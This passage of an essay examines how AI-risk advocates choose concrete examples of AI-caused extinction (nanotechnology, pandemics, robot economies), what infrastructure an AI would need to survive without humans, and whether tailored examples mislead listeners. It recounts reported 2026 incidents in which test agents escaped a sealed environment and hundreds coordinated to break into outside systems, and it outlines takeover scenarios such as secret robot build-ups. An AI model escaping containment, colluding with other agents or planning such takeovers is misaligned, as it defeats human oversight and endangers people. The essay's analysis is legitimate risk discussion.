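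This example was meant to be the mundane one, but a reader replied that both it and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology were "far too fairy tale like", and that a virus made in an ordinary laboratory would do much more to convince sceptics. Someone else answered that people on the site constantly repeat this claim about viruses and that it is wrong. They argued that virologists cannot predict how an altered virus will behave without extensive testing, and that a disease that kills most of its hosts has fewer people left to spread it.

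Two self-described laypeople wanted other examples. One, living in China, found it easiest to imagine an AI permanently cutting off access to information and communications, because daily life there already depends on the internet for almost everything. The other said that detailed stories about nanobots and viruses might "further alienate" people who were already doubtful, and preferred to talk about how easily food supplies and transport could fail. These comments are too few to show which example works best with the public. But a pandemic example can fail to convince someone who knows virology, just as diamondoid failed to convince titotal, so a speaker who tailors his example for a mixed audience has to decide whose doubts to answer.

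Sometimes no choice of mechanism will help. One commenter suspected that sceptics who say an AI couldn't kill us really mean that an AI couldn't be that clever or couldn't be malicious. If a listener gives only a 2% chance that anyone will build a hostile superintelligence, replacing the 5% route with the 40% route raises her overall estimate of disaster from 0.1% to 0.8%, and she will probably be no more worried than before.

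Another commenter argued that the essay's scenario "concedes the entire argument that we should regulate uses not intelligence". The AI in the story needs robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, and people could keep control of those without limiting how intelligent AI becomes. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who chooses familiar examples, because people usually have some idea how to guard against a familiar danger. One answer, from the essay's scenario, is that the AI would already control the systems people use to monitor it. But that answer works only if the listener already accepts that an AI could be very capable and deceptive, and the familiar weapons were supposed to make the argument easier to accept.

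### Keeping the best example back

Some advocates say they have scenarios in mind that they will not publish, because somebody might use them. Such a scenario would be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if published. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, says the most direct way to argue that humanity could go extinct is to describe a detailed and convincing way for it to happen. Each detail strengthens the argument but also makes the disaster easier to bring about. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb, for example, would be excellent evidence that the world is in danger, but publishing them would help people build one.

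Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that people who predict doom never convincingly describe how things will go wrong. He sympathised, but called their vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

In an essay two years later, Nielsen tells a story about Ted Taylor, whom he calls the leading American designer of nuclear weapons. Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to describe it. He openly withheld the example rather than describing a more complicated bomb and letting McPhee think it was the simplest one he knew. Even this gave something away, because after McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own.

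If a speaker withholds an example without replacing it, the listener can see that it's missing and ask why, or give his claim less weight because she can't check it. If he replaces it, she may never know that he held one back. He can also do both, by giving a pandemic as an example and adding that he knows of a worse one he would rather not describe, but a speaker who knew of no worse example could say the same thing.

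Concern about information hazards does not explain why anyone would replace nanotechnology with a pandemic. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story is already public, and nobody can build the machines in it. A detailed pandemic plan would be much more dangerous to publish, because laboratories that work with viruses already exist. Speakers who worry about hazards therefore have a reason to keep the pandemic example vague, which makes it less convincing, but they can safely explain nanotechnology in as much detail as the audience will tolerate.

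Nielsen uses a pandemic in the later essay, where a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design and help release a virus. He says he doesn't intend the scenario to convince anyone, and uses it to work through sceptics' usual objections. He makes the villain human because he thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give whoever used it, whether or not the AI itself got out of control. He worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible will therefore dismiss the whole danger. Since this is his sincere view, he isn't tailoring the example to his audience. An advocate who feared a rogue AI but used the cultist because audiences find him believable would be changing the cause of the harm as well as the means.

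Nielsen also notes that a route to extinction that people can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. This limits what any credible example can do, because the better a listener understands how the disaster would work, the more reason she has to ask why it would take a superintelligence to cause it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, advocates gained some real examples. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

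DT Next's August column *Loss of control* describes how the break-ins changed one journalist's mind about what to cover. The columnist had heard Soares's argument about extinction when they met in May, but thought that writing about it would be premature at best and scaremongering at worst. After the break-ins, the columnist interviewed him again and wrote the article. Defenders of credible examples would predict this change, but it is only one case, and the journalist was still asking how worried to be.

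Soares called the attack on Hugging Face "GPT's first felony" and said nobody had yet worked out how to make AI care about humanity. He was using the attack to explain how an AI can turn out misaligned, and so why it might do harm, rather than how it might kill people.

Other people drew a lesson about cooperation among AI agents. Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used for his headcount, was one of the attack's independent investigators. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had spawned several others. Cotra (2026) recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. She called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his worry about humans losing a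 conflict with machines "just went up a lot". Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 471* that he was most frightened that the agents communicated and showed a kind of selflessness.

Both reactions concern the premise that Karnofsky had to ask his readers to grant. They also matter for the listener who gave a 50% chance that an AI could prepare without anyone switching it off. If the news raises that chance to 80% and she changes nothing else, her total for the four routes goes from 46% to 73%, a larger increase than any new weapon could have produced.

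She shouldn't change her view that much on this evidence alone. The agents were cooperating to cheat on a test, not to overthrow humanity, and they went unnoticed for days rather than months. Karnofsky's scenario had allowed for scattered incidents in which people catch AIs exploiting security holes and keep using AI. Unlike these agents, the AIs he worried about would mostly wait until they could win.

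Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) included the incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, their review of the year since the book appeared. They emphasised that swarms of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. These are early steps in a threat model and are compatible with almost any way an AI could kill people, including nanotechnology.

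In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, the writer Tomas Pueyo (2026) came closer to treating the attack as part of the feared story itself. He describes a script in which an AI escapes onto the internet, becomes uncontrollable, and then neutralises humanity or kills everyone. He says the July attack went "right on script", but it covered only the opening, and the killing remains as hypothetical as before. Pueyo asks whether people should be more scared because an AI escaped or feel safer because they are still alive, and a sceptic who feels safer can now cite the attack too.

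## Can the example be changed without changing the argument?

The attack on Hugging Face didn't show how an AI would kill people, so advocates still have to choose a method, such as a pandemic. In December 2023, several people on the forum LessWrong argued to Yudkowsky, roughly, that if everyone dies, it hardly matters what they die of. He told them that it did matter.

### The December 2023 exchange

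Most of the comments on titotal's article about whether static cling holds proteins together were about chemistry. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, doubted that discussing the strength of materials was worth the trouble, since it seemed to confuse people or put them off. He said that when he instead described an AI that rapidly develops one potential pandemic after another, people took him seriously and apparently changed their priorities. He thought ten pandemics a month would probably get the point across without asking listeners to imagine much beyond existing biology. He guessed that Yudkowsky would object that this undersold the danger.

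Yudkowsky's main objection was that pandemics were not "a locally valid substitute step" in his argument. A step is locally valid if it follows from the steps before it, whether or not the final conclusion is true. Yudkowsky argued that until a superintelligence has its own manufacturing, it makes no sense for it to kill the people who keep its computers switched on. His example was an AI that repurposes algae to build enough computing hardware to run on after humans die.

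Yudkowsky also had a worry closer to the one Sourbut had predicted, that people who hear about a pandemic may imagine a Hollywood plot in which the heroes beat the disease and track down the AI's hideout. He wanted them to hear that the story was a lower bound and that "in real life you just fall over dead". But he allowed that somebody could perhaps make the argument without going beyond biology, and maybe should. His own algae example partly does this, because a living cell with new instructions is easier for a listener to accept than a bacterium made of something like diamond.

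Lucius Bushnaq, another safety researcher, had a version that explained who would do the manufacturing. When people were highly sceptical of nanotechnology but insisted on a concrete example, he sometimes described a pandemic in which the AI controls a treatment that suppresses the disease without curing it. The AI gives the treatment to a small workforce, chosen as unlikely to cause trouble. These workers maintain its hardware and start building a new industrial base while everyone else dies. Bushnaq felt that this had "maybe" been more convincing and had sounded less like science fiction, though he had tried it on fewer than ten people. He was not very worried that it would remind people of films. In his experience, more people can understand that a victory in a film is not evidence about reality than will accept a story with anything resembling Drexler's nanotechnology in it.

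Sourbut then offered several scenarios. The AI might persuade people to build power supplies and data centres that nearly run themselves, or wait for them to do it unprompted. It might wait until capable robots were common and then hack them. It might recruit people willing to betray everyone else in return for a place in its workforce. He thought having several stories ready was the best way to keep listeners from fixating on one. He also pointed out that "covalently bonded bacteria" make some people think of Hollywood too. He could see why Yudkowsky wanted to avoid the response that we'll be fine as long as somebody watches for biohazards.

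A user called roha wanted the least exotic version, in which engineered pandemics kill people and conventional robots, controlled somewhat more cleverly, keep the AI running. Some listeners would decide that humanity could defend itself against this, and roha would then offer them other, equally ordinary scenarios. In roha's view, this scepticism was less harmful than the belief that the main danger is far-fetched science fiction.

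Yudkowsky answered that the claim about robots was false, because a moderately intelligent mind controlling existing robots could not rebuild a collapsed world economy, although one well-directed algal cell could. roha asked why a superintelligence could not do it. Yudkowsky said he rather expected that a superintelligence could do it with existing robots, or with ordinary proteins if for some weird reason it wanted to. roha concluded that they had agreed all along, explaining that "moderate" had meant something like a future GPT-7 rather than a GPT-142.

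Yudkowsky's last answer weakens his first one. If a superintelligence could restart industry with the robots that already exist, it could survive a pandemic it had started, and his complaint is only that the pandemic story leaves out this step. An AI might still prefer to build first and kill later, since that is safer for it. But a speaker who adds the missing step is asking the listener to believe that an AI could rebuild the world economy after a collapse, and the speaker chose the pandemic example to avoid asking for that kind of belief.

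### What an AI needs before it can do without people

The step Yudkowsky found missing is the infrastructure requirement, which Cotra (2026) defined most carefully in *Self-sufficient AI*. She describes a population of AIs, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain it, which could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would first have to avoid powering down, by repairing and eventually replacing everything they run on, and then they would have to grow. More efficient software would allow some extra copies on the same hardware, but after that they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. Over longer periods they would run short of particular materials and have to invent ways around the shortages.

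Cotra says AIs clearly cannot do this today. Her requirement covers deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots and still depend on people because nobody has installed the robots. She thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has long covered self-driving cars, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra discussed the reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a university campus to see delivery robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't.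 Robots break down, and the margins are too thin to pay for constant repairs. Robot hands are also much worse than human ones. Cotra thinks the larger problem is that robots have bad brains, which AI companies are good at fixing.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answered that companies would by then have trained AIs to do those jobs, since it would be profitable, and that sufficiently capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

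Some people think an AI could get by with much less. A LessWrong commenter imagined that everyone dies and leaves behind one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It collects chips and panels from empty houses and builds more robots out of scrap. It has plenty of time, because solar panels last for decades. An opponent objected that the electricity grid would fail within days, but once he realised that the AI did not use the grid, he agreed that it could rebuild "painfully and slowly". The story still depends on one chip being enough to run a mind like von Neumann's. If controlling each robot takes thousands of chips, the AI could run out of chips to scavenge before it could make its own. Another commenter doubted that robots made from salvaged car parts could build others as good as themselves.

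The requirement doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. The research group AI Impacts considers this case in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). An AI with long-term goals takes a risk if it kills everyone before it can run its own supply chain, because it must survive to pursue those goals. An AI without such goals has less to lose, but it also has less reason to gather power and kill people. Murder-suicide does happen among humans, so the exception can't be dismissed.

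Even a suicidal AI might need to keep running for a while. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) lists four things the AI would need, including the ability to keep running without human support. His reason differs from Yudkowsky's. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so the AI would have to keep running after society collapsed to kill the survivors.

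### A test for substitutes

A substitute for nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's argument has to meet the same four conditions. It must remove humanity's ability to resist, though it need not kill everybody. It must meet the infrastructure requirement. It must leave people no time to mount a defence once they understand what is happening. And it must not require a more capable AI than the listener has already accepted as a premise. The table applies these conditions to nanotechnology and to the pandemic stories from the exchange.

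| Example | Ends resistance? | Meets the infrastructure requirement? | Leaves no time for defence? | Needs no extra capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Yes, if such machines are possible | Yes, because the same machines can build hardware | Yes, if preparation stays hidden and the strike is simultaneous | Sets the standard, and the standard is very high |
| Pandemic alone | Perhaps, but isolated survivors are likely | No | Doubtful, because people can isolate themselves once they notice | Yes |
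| Pandemic with a retained workforce | Probably, unless the workforce rebels | Only if a small workforce is enough | Not entirely, because the AI depends on people afterwards | Less science, but much more control over people |
| Pandemic after robots are widespread | Yes, if the robots obey the AI | Yes, if they can repair and replace themselves | At the end, but the build-up may be visible for years | Yes, but someone must have built the robots |

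The second row shows why the pandemic example can lose its advantage in conversation. The listener in the earlier calculation gave a superintelligence a 40% chance of winning with a pandemic and a 5% chance of winning with nanotechnology. If she then asks who will run the power stations, and gives the AI a 25% chance of managing on its own, the pandemic route falls to 10%, which still makes it the better example for her. If she puts that chance below 12.5%, the pandemic route falls below 5%, and nanotechnology would have been the better example.

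Bushnaq's retained workforce would probably have to be very large. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agreed. She asked him whether a mostly automated economy might get by with thousands of people doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. He thought not, because if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there, and the same goes for telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world. A workforce of tens of millions is larger than the population of many countries, and its members have to eat. They would also know what had happened to everybody else, and by stopping work they could do to the AI what it had threatened to do to them.

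But that number may shrink. Lee expects a society of people with earpieces to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra thinks the danger changes when thousands or hundreds of people would be enough, because an AI might then recruit them through coercion or by asking for volunteers. So Bushnaq's example is a poor description of what an AI could do now, but a better one of what an AI could do later.

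The fourth row is the ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters. The Des Moines magazine Cityview (2025) quoted the passage. In mid-2030, when robots already run most of the economy, the AI releases biological weapons, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Yudkowsky's objection to pandemics does not apply here, because the AI has the manufacturing it needs before it kills people. But the forecasters add the assumption that people will build a robot economy and hand it over to the AI. Even an extremely intelligent AI could exist at a time when nobody has done so.

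### Turchin's version without miracles

Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, tried to build a complete substitute for the nanotechnology example in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He first lists what nanotechnology contributes to Yudkowsky's story. It keeps the AI's preparations hidden, kills everyone at once, works without people and takes only weeks to build. It also gives the AI a better computer, so that rival AIs cannot catch up. An AI that builds ordinary robots loses most of these advantages. People can see the factories and bomb them, or cut off the electricity that the AI, unlike people, needs to survive.

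Many people think that nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and that the combination is even less likely. Turchin therefore asks the reader to imagine a world where neither is possible. In that world, an AI secretly takes over one country and rules it through human puppets. It then builds robots that build more robots, partly underground, and finally attacks all the other countries with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

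Turchin acknowledges that the country is most exposed while the robots are multiplying, and that other AIs may use the delay to take countries of their own. He also says that the robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world's, that hiding it could be difficult, and that chip factories would be the main obstacle. He nonetheless suggests that construction might take about a year. Lee thinks that even after somebody has a humanoid robot as good as a person, it would take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable ones. Turchin has removed the miraculous science from the scenario, but its construction schedule is implausible, because a barely superhuman AI working in secret in one country would have to beat Lee's estimate by a factor of ten or more.

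Commenters suggested ways to ease this problem. One argued that the AI would not need secrecy, because companies would willingly buy useful robots and help with whatever the AI could not yet do. Robots would gradually outbid people for land and resources, and the end might look more like a powerful landlord evicting his tenants than a war. The AI would use the existing world economy instead of having to hide a second one. This change moves Turchin's story closer to *AI 2027* and makes it depend on people going along with the change for years.

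Turchin is more persuasive about what the various stories have in common. He writes that an AI without robots can kill everyone and itself, or rule people without killing them. If it wants the planet without the people, it needs machinery that works without them. His short version for general use is that an AI acting on its own goals will create robotic infrastructure that does not depend on humans. This version leaves out the weapon, so there is no mention of viruses or diamond. A commenter pointed out that by this standard the AI in the *Terminator* films blundered, because it started a nuclear war before it had enough robots and destroyed much of its ability to make them.

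### How examples steer policy

Each of these stories suggests a different remedy, even when the speaker has the same one in mind throughout.

The nanotechnology story leaves no time to respond, which fits MIRI's call to halt frontier development. But it supports a halt only with Yudkowsky's premise that a blocked AI would find another path. Without that premise, nanotechnology is another dangerous technology to regulate. Turchin treats the same list of features as places to intervene, and suggests shutting DNA synthesis laboratories or developing ways to detect hostile nanotechnology.

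A pandemic example leads people to think about biosecurity even faster, because biosecurity institutions already exist. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) discusses whether anyone can prevent doom, mentioning kill switches and then a RAND report with nine ways to stop bad actors from using AI to create bioweapons. Those measures target human attackers, not an AI acting for itself.

Vermeer's article shows most clearly how the choice of examples can affect the recommendations. His team studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard them as existential threats, and he recommends a remedy for each: fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance, and restrictions on certain greenhouse chemicals. He also supports AI safety research. He opposes shutting AI development down, but the choice of examples does not explain this. He argues that people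 care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, and he could have said the same if his team had studied nanotechnology.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three methods. The objection is fair, although it is hard to see how anyone could study methods that nobody has thought of. A commenter on the reply said that it needed a concrete example of its own.

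When robots come first in the example, the listener expects years of warning and something visible to count. Cotra wants researchers to map everything needed to keep AIs running and to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, how much they cost and how often they break. A government could reasonably conclude that it should let AI research continue and limit robots when the numbers look bad. The essay *One does not simply replace the humans* encourages this view by arguing that any murderous AI that wants to survive needs time to get people to build factories under its control.

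People who have time to prepare may not use it to defend themselves, though. In these stories people build the robots because they are useful, and Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can. A listener who relies on the warning has to believe that a government would restrict its most productive industry before the robots had done anything wrong. People who already think governments will fail to restrict AI have no obvious reason to expect them to restrict robots.

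Even an ending that passes most of the test can draw an objection to the weapon. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the pandemic in *AI 2027*. The scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by January 2029, so he finds it implausible that by mid-2030 people would not have wearable devices that could print and inject protection against any infection in real time. On the scenario's own assumptions, he argues, technology that makes the attacker stronger should also be available to the defenders. One possible reply is that the AI planning the attack would probably have designed the devices. Buterin himself says that his biological arguments don't cover killer drones the size of mosquitoes. But by then the discussion is about medical equipment, which is more or less the film plot that Yudkowsky was afraid of.

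### When a swap keeps the argument

Whether a substitute example is good enough depends on the conclusion it has to support. Advocates move easily between saying that humanity would lose control, that everyone would die, and that everyone would die at once without warning. An example that supports the first claim may not support the other two.

Loss of control is the conclusion that requires the least from an example. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, the country of nine million surrendered. The example overstates the case, because a German army had already invaded and been fighting there for days, but it does show that a conqueror rarely has to kill most of the people he defeats. The Observatory adds that an AI in control could then cause extinction at whatever pace and by whatever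 means it chose. Bushnaq's pandemic with a retained workforce is enough to support this conclusion if the AI can control enough workers, even though it still needs them. Vermeer's survivors also matter much less here, unless they can organise.

If the conclusion is that everyone dies, the AI must be able to survive without people, or not mind dying with them. A speaker can replace nanotechnology with a pandemic, but then has to explain how the AI will manufacture what it needs. It is usually enough to add that the AI waits to release the disease until robots can run the power stations and chip factories. Yudkowsky has no logical objection to that version, and he and Soares use a pandemic in their own book.

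The claim that nobody would have any warning is much harder to keep when the example changes. People would have some time to react to a pandemic unless the speaker makes the disease extraordinary, and with robots they would have years in which they might notice something. A speaker who expects no warning but describes either one has changed how quickly the threat develops in his model, which also changes the case for acting now. He can fix this by saying that nobody would recognise the build-up as hostile, but that is a claim about human judgement, and listeners may dispute it as fiercely as the chemistry.

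Changing the example can also change the cause of the harm. A speaker might start with a superintelligence acting for itself, then switch examples and end up recommending the RAND report's controls on malicious users.

An advocate can keep most of Yudkowsky's argument and leave out the disputed chemistry by saying that an AI would first make itself independent of people and might then use a disease. But the listener can then ask when such independence will be possible, and Cotra and Lee, who have both thought about this carefully, give estimates about forty years apart.

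## When does an example chosen for its audience mislead?

A listener who hears a sound example about a pandemic may still wrongly conclude that the speaker expects one. Whether he has misled her depends partly on his exact words and partly on what she asked. Philosophers have worked on this kind of problem for centuries, mostly with priests, politicians and witnesses in mind, and several of their distinctions apply here.

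### Is misleading better than lying?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, illustrates the difference between lying and misleading with a speaker who wants to pass as an authority on statistics. If the speaker says "I'm an expert on statistics", knowing that this is false, she is lying. If she truthfully says that she has appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel, hoping the audience will conclude that she is an expert, she is misleading them.

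Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012) distinguishes lying from misleading. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she holds that a speaker lies if he says something he believes to be false and takes himself to be in a "warranting context", where he explicitly or implicitly guarantees that his words are true. Slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony don't count as lies. A speaker can lie without expecting anyone to believe him, as when a frightened witness denies having seen a murder even though he knows that everyone is aware of the security footage. Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", was misleading but not a lie, provided that the relationship was over when he said it.

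Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, outside a few special contexts, misleading is no better than lying, so someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. She thinks many people believe misleading is better because they confuse judging what someone did with judging what sort of person he is.

Saul's opponents sometimes argue that a misled listener shares the blame because she drew the false conclusion herself. Saul responds by comparing two mugging victims, one who keeps to safe areas and one who wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The second victim helped to bring the crime about, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer finds the comparison unsettling, because a listener has to do something to form a false belief, whereas the careless victim only has to be there. Even if the reviewer is right, this does little to excuse an advocate,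 because a listener who has never heard of molecular nanotechnology isn't being careless when she fails to suspect that the speaker has it in mind.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, gives a better reason to condemn lying more strongly than misleading. When people catch a speaker misleading them, they can no longer trust what he implies, but they can still trust what he says outright, so they can check an implication by asking him a direct question. When they catch him lying, they can't trust his answers either. *Better Lie!* argues that misleading is worse because it exploits a greater trust, since the speaker relies on the listener to work out the false message as well as to accept it.

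In their review of Saul's book, MacAulay and Stainton (2013) side with the common opinion, which she rejects, that lying is generally worse than misleading. They also point out that even Saul thinks lying is worse on the witness stand, in political interviews, and where professional duties or explicit rules apply. AI campaigners often speak in settings like these. But none of these views makes deliberate misleading innocent, so an advocate can't clear himself just by showing that everything he said was true.

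### What may a listener infer?

Implicature is what an utterance conveys beyond what it literally states. The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the term, thought that listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. According to his maxims, a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs and no more, avoids saying what he believes to be false or has no evidence for, keeps to the point, and is clear. If a driver says she is out of petrol and a passer-by tells her there is a garage round the corner, she will assume he thinks it is open, although he hasn't said so. Webber adds that people in a conversation are obliged to assume cooperation, so the driver's inference is reasonable.

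Tailored examples mislead mostly by breaking the maxim about giving enough information. A listener who asks how an AI would kill people will tend to assume that the speaker isn't holding back an answer he thinks is much better. How much she infers from his example depends on how she thinks speakers generally choose examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with a 30% chance that he mainly expects a pandemic. She thinks that speakers who expect a pandemic mention one 90% of the time, and that speakers who expect something else do so 30% of the time. When he mentions a pandemic, her estimate of the chance that he expects one rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 56%.

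If she knows that advocates of every kind mention pandemics 90% of the time because audiences find them believable, she learns nothing from his example about what he expects, and her estimate stays at 30%. Defenders of tailoring often point out that teachers choose examples for their pupils all the time. This does no harm in a classroom because pupils know that the examples are chosen for teaching, and they don't take a maths problem as a report of real events. A legislator at her first briefing on AI doesn't know how the people briefing her choose their examples, so those examples can mislead her about what they expect.

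### Borrowed premises

A speaker may also argue from what his listener already believes. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke described pressing a man with the consequences of his own principles or concessions, and called this *argumentum ad hominem*, a term that did not yet mean a personal attack. He warned that showing a man he is wrong does not show that his opponent is right.

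Suppose a listener thinks nanotechnology is impossible but believes any competent laboratory could make a virus that would end civilisation. An advocate can tell her that her belief about the virus implies that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. But some people who know virology would say she is wrong about the laboratory. If they are right, she has reached her conclusion from a false premise, and an advocate who knew it was false has exploited her mistake.

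Locke's warning concerns what such an argument proves. John Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, also says what the speaker must disclose. Rawls asks how citizens with very different religions and philosophies could justify laws to one another, and he describes two kinds of talk that can support this justification without being part of it. In declaration, people set out their own doctrine and show how it leads them to accept a fair constitution, without expecting anyone else to share the doctrine. In reasoning from conjecture, they argue from what they believe someone else's doctrine to be. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that religious toleration follows from the limits God has set to human liberty. The atheist is offering a reason the believer could accept, without claiming that God has set any limits.

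Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must explain openly what he is doing and say that he does not assert the premises. An advocate who describes the nanotechnology he expects is doing something like what Rawls calls declaration. If he argues from a sceptic's belief that only familiar technology matters, he is doing something like conjecture. Karnofsky's argument without superintelligence is a long example of this. The parallel is loose, because Rawls had moral and religious doctrines in mind, not disputes about whether a machine can exist. But his condition makes just as much sense in those disputes, because a listener who knows that the speaker has borrowed a premise can ask him why he doesn't hold it himself.

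The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman, in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), develops Rawls's idea and defends it against the charges that it is insincere, that it is culturally imperialist, and that outsiders lack the authority to reason from other people's beliefs. The charge about authority is also a problem for AI campaigners, because an advocate who has read a little virology may argue from a mistaken idea of what virologists think.

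Schwartzman's earlier essay *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) distinguishes sincerity from candour. In everyday terms, a sincere speaker believes what he says, while a candid one also volunteers things he could have kept to himself. Much of the argument over tailored examples is about speakers who are sincere but not candid.

### Four ways to mention a pandemic

A speaker might expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology and think a pandemic is possible but less likely. He could bring up the pandemic in any of four ways.

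An advocate who says "it will probably use a pandemic" is claiming that a pandemic is more likely than not. If he believes that claim is false, then making it in a lecture, an interview or a committee hearing is a lie on Saul's definition, even if the AI really is dangerous and the example helps the listener see that.

A speaker can't justify the sentence by privately giving it another meaning. In *Jennifer Saul's "Lying, Misleading, and What is Said"* (Zeringue 2012), Saul recalls the Jesuit doctrine of equivocation, under which a priest could truthfully deny being a priest if he silently added "of Apollo". Similarly, because Yudkowsky's machines would multiply in the air and get into people's bodies, a speaker could say "pandemic" and silently add "of tiny robots". His audience, like any other English speakers, would still think he meant a disease.

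He commits himself to much less if he says "It could, for instance, use a pandemic." He believes a pandemic is one of the things the AI could use, and by saying "for instance" he tells her there are others. This is an honest answer if she asked whether an AI could do it at all. But if she asked how it would happen, she is more likely to take the pandemic as his best guess, and he misleads her if he foresees this and wants it.

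The speaker also implies that a pandemic is a serious option. If someone tells a foreigner planning a trip from London to Edinburgh that people could, for instance, walk, the statement is true, but the foreigner has good reason to complain. If the speaker thinks an AI that released a pathogen would soon lose its own power supply, his example misleads in the same way, whatever he thinks about nanotechnology.

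Speakers often go on to say that a pandemic would be "enough", and one of Saul's examples uses the word in the same way. Two nurses are discussing whether a patient called Dave needs more heart medicine. One of them wants Dave to die, so he says, "Dave's had enough," without saying enough of what. On Saul's account, a speaker who leaves his words incomplete like this lies only if he believes that every acceptable completion is false. A pandemic might be enough to kill most people, enough to end organised resistance, or enough to leave the AI in charge of a working world. A speaker who believes the first and doubts the last hasn't lied, but he has misled his listener if he knows she is wondering whether the AI would win.

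The third version is "even with nothing beyond today's tools, it could use a pandemic". The word "even" marks a concession, so a listener who notices it will realise that he thinks the AI would have better tools. This nearly meets Rawls's condition. He could meet it fully by saying, "I expect it would invent something much better, but suppose it couldn't."

This version is the most open about what he expects, but it also makes the strongest claim about the world. He is saying that an AI could do this with existing laboratories and, if he means that it would win, with existing robots. A speaker who expects, as Yudkowsky does, that a superintelligence could manage with those can use this sentence honestly. But one who thinks the AI would need robots that nobody has built yet is asserting, or at least strongly implying, something he doesn't believe, and the generous-sounding "even" makes this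 harder to spot.

In the fourth case, the listener asks the speaker, "What do you yourself expect?" If he answers "a pandemic", he has lied, because in reply to her question this means that he expects one. If he answers "well, it could use a pandemic", every word is true, but she will naturally take it as his expectation. He has deliberately misled her after she took the one precaution available to her.

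Webber's example of this precaution is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard never answered yes or no. Webber thinks Howard would rather let viewers see that he had been trying to mislead them than risk being caught in a lie. An advocate who keeps returning to pandemics when questioned this way will make a similar impression. He would do better to say "nanotechnology, or something as powerful, though I can't prove it", or to say that he would rather not answer.

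A speaker may also have no opinion about whether a pandemic would work, and use the example because he has heard other advocates use it and noticed that audiences accept it. Webber, adapting the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, considers people who assert things they neither believe nor disbelieve while hiding their indifference. He ranks this as worse than misleading but not as bad as lying, since the speaker still avoids saying anything he thinks is false. This practice is probably more common than lying among busy campaigners with a standard set of slides.

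### Can leaving something out be a lie?

All four speakers leave out nanotechnology, and some people would call them all liars for it. After Gabe and Leahy published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, readers told Gabe that lies of omission are not lies. They argued that otherwise nobody would need to add "of omission", and a courtroom oath wouldn't have to demand "the whole truth" as well as the truth.

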